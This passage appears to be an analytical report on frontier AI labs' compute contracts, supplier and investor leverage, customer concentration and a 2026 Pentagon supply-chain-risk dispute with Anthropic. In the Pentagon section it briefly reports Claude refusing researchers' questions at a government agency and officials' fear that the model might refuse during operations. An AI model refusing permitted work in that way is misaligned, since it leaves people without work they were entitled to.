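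Another company may build a whole site for one lab. Nscale, a data-centre developer, is preparing a building in West Virginia with about 460 megawatts of power for Anthropic and expects to open it by late 2027, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's programme for running its own infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, relies on sites like this. Partners provide the land, power and buildings. Anthropic leases most of the chips separately, so it can reserve a building years ahead and choose the chips later, when better ones may be on sale.

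Finally, a lab or its parent can own the data centre and the chips. SpaceX, which owns xAI, does this at its Colossus and Colossus II sites. SpaceX said in its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II while renting some capacity at both sites to Anthropic. It can decide how much capacity to keep for Grok, as long as it provides what it has already promised its customers.

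Google DeepMind gets its compute from its parent company, which designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centres. Meta also owns large data centres but rents compute too, and in 2025 it agreed to pay the cloud company CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion. No outside supplier could cut off most of the compute at any of these three labs over a leadership dispute. Their researchers may still struggle to get enough of it, since DeepMind, for example, can't use the TPUs that Google has promised to Anthropic.

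### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The table uses the figures from Tom's Hardware's summary of the main terms in Anthropic's October prospectus, except for Google's, which Anthropic raised from $114.5 billion a week later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
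| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a material breach that Google fails to fix |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a material breach that Amazon fails to fix |
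| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After an unfixed material breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After missed targets or an unfixed material breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | After missed milestones or an unfixed material breach; either side can end most of it if Lambda can't secure a site |
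| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a material breach that AMD fails to fix |

Amazon's $110 billion is a minimum, while SpaceX's $120.5 billion is a maximum. If Anthropic buys less than $110 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it must pay the difference for computing it never used, according to Mint's *Explained*.

A material breach is a serious failure to do what the contract requires. If Anthropic dismissed its chief executive or lost half its researchers, that would not put Amazon in breach, so Anthropic would have to keep paying.

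Less is public about when the suppliers can leave. The Broadcom leases bind both sides unless one defaults, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus. Published accounts of the Amazon and Google contracts describe when Anthropic can leave, but not when Amazon or Google can. Cloud contracts normally let a supplier stop service if the customer doesn't pay, and these probably do too.

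### The SpaceX exit clause

Both companies' filings confirm the 90-day termination right. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two accounts. In June SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October the companies had enlarged the deal. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, probably in December 2026. Neither side can give notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

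If one company gave notice at the first opportunity, the agreements would end between early April and late June 2027. The range is this wide because Anthropic has published only the months in which the initial periods end. By then, Anthropic would have paid at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion reported in headlines.

Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX gave one likely reason when it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in a letter that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the agreements ended. On 11 November an X account circulated a supposed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts, which said the deal would not last beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed it. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according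 to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice.

### Clauses that nobody outside has seen

SpaceX didn't file the contracts themselves. When the SEC's staff asked why, the company argued that it was not substantially dependent on them, partly because of the 90-day exit. Google and Amazon disclose even less about their supply deals with Anthropic, which appear in their filings only as part of larger totals, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

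The most important unknown for a leadership dispute is whether the contracts have change-of-control clauses, which let one side end or renegotiate a contract if the other comes under new ownership. These clauses commonly apply to a merger or the sale of most of the voting shares, and some also apply when most of the board is replaced. Dismissing a chief executive would not normally trigger one, but it could trigger a separate key-person clause, which lets the supplier end the contract if named individuals leave. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Cape Fear Advisors reports either kind of clause in Anthropic's compute contracts, but their accounts rely on the company's summaries, which could omit one.

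Outsiders also don't know which customer a supplier serves first when it runs short, what it owes if it delivers late, or whether Anthropic may transfer or resell capacity it doesn't need. A new management team would have to answer all these questions within its first weeks.

### Why the reported totals differ

Newspapers have given totals for Anthropic's commitments that range from $417 billion to about $900 billion.

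| Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $417 billion | Compute and infrastructure leases that begin in 2026 and 2027 |
| $518 billion | Planned spending with six partners, from the confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Every compute deal named in the October prospectus, including ceilings and estimates |
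| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total on 10 November |

Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give the lowest figure for Anthropic's computing commitments, about $417 billion, which they describe as future leases. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which summarizes a Fortune article, explains how reserved capacity raises the total to $542–567 billion. That range excludes at least some of the minimum payments Anthropic has promised for cloud services. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, at $265.6 billion in June. Adding these to the leases gives about $683 billion, though the two figures may have different dates and may count some of the same contracts.

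Tom's Hardware calculated the total of about $800 billion itself, and MarketWatch reached a similar one. The Tom's Hardware total includes $145 billion to $170 billion for AMD and future TPUs, neither of which has a fixed price. Without them, the named deals come to $637 billion. Anthropic's November totals exclude payments without a fixed price, so at least $250 billion of the $895.4 billion must come from increases and deals that Tom's Hardware didn't list. Much of that is presumably for Anthropic Direct's data centres.

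The best total for what Anthropic may have to pay is $900.9 billion, which IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports from the 10 November amendment, but this overstates what Anthropic must pay whatever happens. About $213.8 billion of the 2 November total depended on conditions or on termination rights that someone could already use, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion by September 2027. SpaceX's full rate would exceed $4.3 billion in two months, so the $213.8 billion probably doesn't include much of the SpaceX deal, and Anthropic could escape more of the total than that figure.

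OpenAI's commitments are harder to add up because it has filed for a listing confidentially and there is no public prospectus. The best-known figures come from announcements in 2025. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) listed a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, 10 gigawatts of compute with Nvidia and 6 gigawatts with AMD. Later that autumn, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and Altman put its total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

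On those figures, OpenAI had promised more than Anthropic has now. They don't show that OpenAI's fixed obligations are larger, because outsiders don't know how much of the $1.4 trillion it could cancel. The Nvidia arrangement began as a letter of intent, some of the others depended on unbuilt sites, and OpenAI may have changed the terms since.

### Capacity that arrives late or not at all

A lab may not get the machines it has contracted for. Some of Anthropic's suppliers have to borrow money, find a site and connect it to the grid before they can deliver anything. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned investors that if these suppliers' financing fails, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

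Nscale has promised only its best efforts to obtain financing. If Lambda, another cloud company, fails to secure the lease on a data centre, $34.9 billion of its $41.3 billion contract can end. Musk wrote on X in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres, and predicted that many small cloud companies would fail. He has an interest in saying so because SpaceX competes with them for customers.

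SpaceX could withdraw its capacity by the spring of 2027, but Nscale's building is not due until late that year, and Anthropic expects to make nearly all its conditional payments after September. If SpaceX left early, Anthropic would have to replace a very large amount of compute during those months, probably at short-term prices. Anthropic might still choose to leave first, because SpaceX's capacity is expensive and Anthropic says it wants to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term compute.

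Construction delays can also help a lab in trouble. Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so billing starts later if a building is late. A lab that had just lost half its researchers might welcome the extra time before it has to pay.

### Moving a model between chips

Anthropic's models run on Nvidia and AMD chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A lab can copy a model's weights from one kind of chip to another in hours, but adapting the software takes much longer.

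A model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, using small programs called kernels. Engineers write a fast kernel to suit a particular chip's memory size and the way it does arithmetic. A kernel written for an Nvidia chip won't run on a TPU. Compilers can translate more general code, but the result is often slower until someone tunes it. A large model must also be spread over many chips, and the best way to divide it depends on how they are connected.

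Then the engineers have to check that the model still gives the same answers. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and small errors can accumulate over a long training run. Anthropic described the difficulty in September 2025, after faults had made Claude's answers worse for some weeks. A misconfiguration on its TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a hidden fault in the TPU compiler sometimes made the model choose the wrong word. Engineers took weeks to find the causes, even though Anthropic had plenty of experience with TPUs.

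Running a finished model on a new kind of chip is therefore easier than moving a training run to one partway through. A lab that has never used TPUs might need months to train on them efficiently. Anthropic has already done much of this work, and its own coordination software now distributes jobs across all four kinds of chip. The company says this lowers its costs and its dependence on any one supplier.

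Even Anthropic couldn't move all its work to other chips at once, because the other suppliers' chips are already in use. Switching also depends on the people who wrote the kernels and know why they fail. If they left in a dispute, the lab would keep its contracts for four kinds of chip but might be able to use only two well. A departing team can restart more easily if its new sponsor uses a chip the team already knows. Former Anthropic researchers would therefore have more sponsors to choose from than people from a lab that had used only Nvidia.

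Nvidia remains the hardest supplier to avoid, although its position has weakened since the spring. In May, the research firm IDC (2026) argued that Anthropic's first SpaceX deal reinforced Nvidia's dominance, because Anthropic's largest new capacity agreement relied on Nvidia chips despite the company's ties to Amazon and Google. Anthropic's Broadcom and Google contracts, mostly for TPUs, now total about $282 billion, while its four largest Nvidia-based deals total about $251 billion if it spends the maximum allowed.

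### If revenue falls and the bills don't

The SpaceX contract shows roughly how a dispute could strain a lab's finances. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX's charges would equal 55% of that. If a leadership dispute drove away 30% of the revenue, monthly revenue would fall to $3.96 billion and the charges would equal 78% of it.

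Anthropic's other compute bills make this worse. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the same period. If that is right, its other compute and infrastructure cost about $1.6 billion a month, and the full SpaceX rate would bring the monthly total to about $4.7 billion.

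| Monthly revenue | SpaceX's share | All compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5.65 billion (third quarter) | 55% | 83% |
| $3.96 billion (third quarter, less 30%) | 78% | 119% |
| $6.75 billion (October's pace) | 46% | 70% |
| $4.73 billion (October's pace, less 30%) | 66% | 100% |

The last two rows use the annual rate of $81 billion that Anthropic reported for the end of October, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO: AI Firm Raises $81.3B*. A few more months of growth would lower the percentages further, but they would rise as Microsoft, Broadcom and others began charging for new capacity. None of the percentages includes salaries.

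From early 2027, Anthropic can end its SpaceX contract and owe only about three more months of payments, or $9.3 billion, so this contract is also a poor example of a fixed cost. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic can leave the other four, with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, only if the supplier fails. Those four average about $66 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's pace.

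The calculation so far leaves out Anthropic's cash. Revenue of $3.96 billion a month is $47.5 billion a year, about $22 billion less than the $69.8 billion Anthropic expected to pay on its commitments in the twelve months after September. That gap is less than a fifth of the cash and short-term investments it held before its listing, which raised roughly $105 billion more. Salaries and other costs would widen the gap, but the company could still pay its bills for the first year.

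The following years look harder. Anthropic's commitments come to more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO: AI firm prices shares at $83*. If revenue stayed at $47.5 billion a year and Anthropic spent all of it on compute, the company would be about $250 billion short by the end of 2030, slightly more than its September cash and listing proceeds combined. It could borrow, but not cheaply. The investment company Blackstone expects rating agencies to grade Anthropic's debt BB+, just below investment grade, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*.

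A shrinking lab would also try to use less compute or sell what it didn't need. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion of it on training, research and internal use. If many of the researchers left, the new managers could use some of that compute to serve paying customers, since Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its supply. This would help less if customers were leaving too. The lab could then try to resell the capacity if its contracts allowed it, though buyers might insist on a large discount.

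Compute contracts are therefore unlikely to force a well-funded lab's board to give way within days, as OpenAI's board did. Such a lab would have perhaps two or three years to rebuild its team and start growing again before the commitments became unmanageable. A lab with little cash would have far less time.

### What happens to the machines in a dispute

If a lab's board dismisses the founder and 300 researchers resign with him, the lab still has its compute the next day, because the contracts are with the company and not with its managers. The new managers also have to pay the next bill under those contracts.

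The 300 researchers have the opposite problem. They have no bills, but they also have no machines. The full rate in SpaceX's June prospectus was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or about $3,850 per chip per month. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost the new team about $190 million a month, or $2.3 billion a year, before it had anything to sell. A famous founder might raise that much, but raising it would take time, and the suppliers' best capacity is usually already reserved. The quicker solution is a sponsor that has spare machines and will employ the whole team, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. In the earlier bargaining example, such a sponsor raised the team's share from 45 to 70.

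A supplier can therefore strengthen either side without breaking a contract. It can choose who gets its uncommitted capacity, whether to give the lab more time to pay, and whether to use any termination right it has. From early 2027, SpaceX could give Anthropic notice, hire the researchers who had left and, three months later, let them train models on the same chips. Amazon couldn't easily do this with capacity it had already committed, unless its contract contains an unreported exit clause.

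A supplier's choice would depend heavily on what the lab still owed it. Amazon expects at least $110 billion from Anthropic over ten years, and helping the departing team build a rival could weaken Anthropic's ability to pay. Amazon would probably prefer a settlement that kept the staff and the company together. SpaceX would lose less by backing the team, because it has no such long-term guarantee, trains a competing model and says it could easily place its chips with another customer.

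SpaceX might not do so, though. Anthropic may be paying more than a new team could. SpaceX's largest customer has been identified as Anthropic, which implies that Anthropic supplied about a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX's finance chief said in October that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. An owner earning such returns might hesitate to give the chips to 300 people with no revenue. Suppliers could also wait to see which side was winning. That would favour the board at first, because the lab could go on training and selling models while the departing team looked for machines.

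### Do many suppliers make a lab safe?

Anthropic buys from at least eight suppliers and can use four kinds of chip, so its defenders can argue that no single company could shut it down and that it has already solved much of this problem. After the first SpaceX deal, the research firm PitchBook raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5 to 8 in *Anthropic* (2026). But it acknowledged that SpaceX was a direct competitor and could end the deal on the same terms as Anthropic could.

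The argument is right about the loss of one supplier. If SpaceX ended its contract, Anthropic would have to ration compute and postpone some work, but Claude would stay online. By contrast, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for almost all its compute in November 2023 and would have had nowhere else to run ChatGPT if Microsoft had cut it off.

Having many suppliers protects a lab against losing compute but not against losing customers, because it still owes each supplier a minimum payment. Suppose a lab needs 100 units of compute and buys them all from one company. If demand falls to 70, it has one contract to renegotiate, with a supplier that badly wants it to survive. If it has instead promised to buy 20 units from each of five companies, it still owes for 100, and each supplier has a reason to let the other four make the concessions.

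Several suppliers can also fail for the same reason. Nscale and Lambda need outside financing, so a credit shortage could delay both. Broadcom and Google supply TPUs, so a fault in the design would affect both contracts. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design.

Having more suppliers may even make a mass exit easier. Any company with enough capacity to serve a frontier lab could also sponsor a team that had left one, and engineers who have worked with four kinds of chip could be useful to almost any of these companies. For now, this effect is limited because most of the machines already have customers. If chips became plentiful, the lab could replace its compute more cheaply and easily, but departing researchers could also get compute more cheaply and easily, and the lab would still have to pay the prices it agreed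 to during the shortage.

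## Partners who are also investors, sellers and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent machines to frontier labs, and they also own shares in them, sell their models and train competing ones. A partner with several of these roles can affect a leadership dispute without a vote on who runs the lab.

### What each role allows

| Role | What the partner can do in a dispute | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
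| Shareholder | Vote on directors, refuse to invest more, or sell | Some partners' shares carry no votes |
| Licensee | Go on using the lab's models, whoever runs the lab | The models age, and the licence ends |
| Sales channel | Steer customers towards other models | Customers may insist on the lab's model |
| Competitor | Hire the lab's staff and offer its customers a replacement | It needs spare compute and a good enough model |

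A company that invests in a lab, sells to it and competes with it often has conflicting interests. If the lab's researchers leave, the company loses money on its shares but may gain some of the lab's customers and perhaps the researchers. A licence is unusually useful in a crisis because the company can rely on it without persuading anyone, whereas a shareholder with a few per cent of the votes needs allies.

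### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, selling OpenAI's models to businesses through Azure. It later increased its commitments to $13 billion and had paid $11.6 billion of that by September 2025, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. In return it had a capped claim on OpenAI's profits, a share of its revenue and a licence to its technology.

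Under an exception in the licence, Microsoft would lose access to new technology if OpenAI created AGI, which the companies defined as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. The clause gave the directors possible leverage over their largest investor, but it did not help them in November 2023, because GPT-4 plainly did not meet the definition and Microsoft already had it.

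In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft exchanged its capped claim for ordinary ownership. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code* reported that Microsoft received a 27% stake, which was then worth about $135 billion. The companies extended Microsoft's licence to 2032 and widened it to include models built after AGI. Independent experts would now have to verify any claim to have reached AGI, which OpenAI's board could previously decide alone. OpenAI could buy compute elsewhere without offering Microsoft the business first, and Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself.

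Amazon soon tested what was left of Microsoft's exclusivity. In February 2026 it said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud business became the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. Microsoft objected but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company. Two months later Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again.

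| Microsoft's right | By 2023 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Capped claim on profits | About 27% of the company | Keeps its shares |
| Licence to models | Exclusive, up to AGI | To 2032, including models after AGI | To 2032, non-exclusive |
| Research methods | Access to some | Until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever came first | OpenAI is ending transfers that Microsoft does not need for its products |
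| Cloud | Exclusive provider | OpenAI can buy compute elsewhere | OpenAI can sell on any cloud, but normally launches on Azure first |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | 20% | 20%, until verified AGI | 20% until 2030, up to a total cap |

The main April terms come from Microsoft (2026). Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported the 20% rate and the removal of the AGI clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's thinking told the newspaper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

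Particle News, a news aggregator, reported that OpenAI's revenue-share payments are capped at $38 billion, a figure neither company has confirmed. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales. Particle News also estimated Microsoft's stake at 26.79%, or $228 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. That percentage may not account for all the new shares OpenAI issued when it raised $122 billion at that valuation.

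### Why a licensed partner loses less

If a lab breaks apart, an ordinary investor has shares in a weaker company, but a partner that also has a licence to the lab's models can keep selling products built on them. If the partner has spare compute, it can also hire the people who left.

The earlier bargaining example shows roughly how much this matters. A sponsor could keep 20 of the 60 that the team would be worth elsewhere, and the owners got 40 if the team stayed but only 20 if it left. An investor with 27% of the lab would therefore lose 5.4 if the team left. If that investor were also the sponsor, it would gain 20 to set against that loss. Even if rival bidders forced it to give the team all but 6 of the 60, it would still have a net gain of 0.6.

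The example leaves out what a partner earns from the intact lab. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. If a fracture halved those payments, Microsoft would lose about $5 billion a quarter, so it now has a stronger reason to keep OpenAI together than it had in 2023.

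Microsoft's licence would also be less help to a team leaving OpenAI to join it than it would have been in 2023, because OpenAI is ending the transfer of frontier research beyond what Microsoft needs to sell products. Microsoft could keep running OpenAI's existing models until 2032, but those models would fall behind within months, and researchers who joined Microsoft would have to be more careful about which of OpenAI's secrets they used.

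Microsoft has been preparing to rely less on OpenAI. On an earnings call in 2026, it told investors that it had begun selling its own MAI models to commercial customers, while using OpenAI's technology to improve its products and cut their costs. The MAI models cover tasks such as transcription and image generation, so they aren't evidence that Microsoft could replace OpenAI's best model.

OpenAI's employees have more potential backers if they want to leave. Amazon has compute, plans to take a stake in OpenAI and sells its products. OpenAI's looser ties to Microsoft therefore protect it from pressure by one partner, but may let a dissatisfied team seek backing from Amazon as well as Microsoft.

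### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon and Google own much of Anthropic but have little formal say in who runs it. By early 2026, Amazon's investment of about $8 billion was worth $74.2 billion on paper, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon held $32 billion of this in non-voting preferred stock and $42.2 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Google owned roughly 14%, and its contract capped the stake at 15%. Court documents reported in 2025 showed that Google then had no votes, no board seat and no right to send a board observer.

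If Anthropic's directors dismissed its chief executive, neither Google nor Amazon could vote them out, because their shares carry no votes. Both companies could still threaten to withhold money. In April 2026 Google promised up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depended on Anthropic meeting milestones. Amazon had committed up to $20 billion beyond what it had already paid. Anthropic had enough cash that it could survive without this money, but a public refusal from either company might frighten other investors and customers.

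The cloud companies' influence over sales is probably greater. Financial Express reports the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through their marketplaces, where businesses buy software and AI models from many suppliers.

| Period | Share through cloud marketplaces | Approximate amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | 47% | $2.2 billion |
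| First half of 2026 | 48% | $7.8 billion |

A business that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud can often try a competing model without signing with a new supplier. Google and Amazon sell their own models, Gemini and Nova, alongside Claude in their cloud marketplaces. Anthropic told investors that cloud companies might give it worse terms than their own products on pricing, product placement or "access to compute or sales incentives". During a leadership dispute, a cloud company's sales staff could start recommending a competing model.

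Amazon and Google would have good reasons not to steer customers away from Claude. They would be hurting their own investment in Anthropic and a customer that has promised each of them more than $100 billion for compute. A cloud company might instead reassure customers that Claude would stay available while Anthropic resolved its problems. Amazon's choice is harder to predict because it also plans to invest in OpenAI, so some of the customers it steered away from Claude would go to another lab it partly owned.

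Microsoft's licence gives it rights to OpenAI's technology for years, whatever happens to OpenAI. Nothing published suggests that Amazon or Google has a similar licence from Anthropic. Without one, they could hire Anthropic's researchers if the company split, but would have to be careful about its trade secrets. They would therefore lose more than Microsoft would from a similar split at OpenAI, and should be keener for the two sides to settle.

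### A few large customers

Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. None accounted for more than 10%. In 2025 its two largest customers accounted for 12% each, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Anthropic has therefore become less dependent on any one buyer.

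These customers could leave quickly. ITPro reports that usage-based fees made up 83% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and that many of the main customers have no long-term contract. Losing all five would reduce Anthropic's revenue by nearly the 30% considered in the section on compute. They are unlikely to leave together over a change of chief executive, but several might leave if rivals released better models while Anthropic was losing researchers.

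Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year by the end of September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Having this many customers would limit the damage from losing a large one. It would help less if they had all bought Claude for the same reason, such as its ability to write code, and a rival's model became better at that.

### When a lab cuts off its customers

Customers depend on labs too, and a lab can withdraw a model more easily than most suppliers can withdraw a product. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding tool company, less than a week's notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase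 fell through, and Anthropic restored access after Cognition bought Windsurf instead.

OpenAI took a similar step against Cursor, a more popular coding tool, after SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November and said it would supply no future models before then. It argued that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI used OpenAI's models to help train its own.

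OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. At least some of the frontier labs' contracts evidently include such clauses.

OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, as *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept its access to OpenAI's models and gained access to the advanced Astra model. OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections over how its models and their outputs are used, but neither company published the financial terms.

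OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data-centre capacity. Cursor may also have been less dependent on OpenAI than the August announcement implied, and a threat to withdraw a model is weak if customers can easily choose another. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models served only 5% of its customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

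Anthropic supplied the most obvious alternative. Its co-founder Tom Brown promised to "continue to increase compute to support Claude models in Cursor" and said he was excited about the tool's future at SpaceX. A year earlier Anthropic had refused to supply Windsurf because a competitor might buy it, yet it offered Cursor more compute after a competitor had bought it. Cursor was probably a more valuable customer, but SpaceX was also renting Anthropic a large amount of compute and could soon end the contract. Offending SpaceX could have put that compute at risk, but Anthropic has not said whether this affected its decision.

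### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A government can be a lab's customer and also decide who else may buy from it. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used both roles against Anthropic in 2026.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", without Anthropic's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would treat the company as a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, under two laws. The decision allowed the department to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

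The government argues that the military cannot rely on a model whose maker may object to how the military uses it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described broader restrictions than the two Anthropic emphasises. He complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

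Anthropic says the government punished it for stating its views in public. It also argued that one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers only malicious conduct, which Hegseth had not alleged. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in court, arguing that Hegseth had announced the result before carrying out the review the law requires, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

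In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one law, ruling that it was retaliation for protected speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the one made under the other law by two votes to one. It ruled that this law did not require malice and that the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

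Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points to weaknesses in the government's evidence. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery. The Pentagon also kept using Claude, including during the war with Iran, which makes it hard to believe that officials thought the model too unreliable to use. They could still reasonably have worried about depending on it for longer.

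Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Unless the ruling changes, government contractors may have to identify where they use Claude, report it, and remove it from work for the Pentagon.

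Anthropic kept growing despite the designation. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier, although it might have sold more without the dispute. The government also has reasons to want Anthropic's help. Michael himself described Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, as "a separate national security moment".

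### The order that switched off the top models

In the summer of 2026, a government order reportedly affected far more of Anthropic's customers at once. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that Anthropic had been ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models, and that "the only way to comply in time was to switch them off for everyone." Karstens is an outside executive, and he did not explain the order's legal basis or say how long the shutdown lasted.

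Anthropic may have had no narrower option, because a lab usually knows who pays for an account and where the user appears to be, but not the user's citizenship. A bank in New York might have employees from thirty countries using Claude through one contract. Checking everyone's citizenship would take weeks, so a lab with only a short time to comply would have to cut off the Americans too.

A shutdown like this would do more immediate damage than most resignations. In a survey of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, also cited by ITPro, 47% said their businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off service the next day. A rule against foreign nationals could also apply to the lab's own staff. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, and frontier labs employ many researchers from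 abroad. A government could then cut some researchers off from the models they work on without anyone resigning.

### Did pressure divide Anthropic or unite it?

The limited evidence suggests that the Pentagon dispute did not divide Anthropic's leaders. When the company published its prospectus in October, eight months after the dispute became public, all seven co-founders were still in the group that was to hold the founders' special voting share. But they also had very large sums at stake in the coming listing, so the fact that they stayed together does not prove that they agreed.

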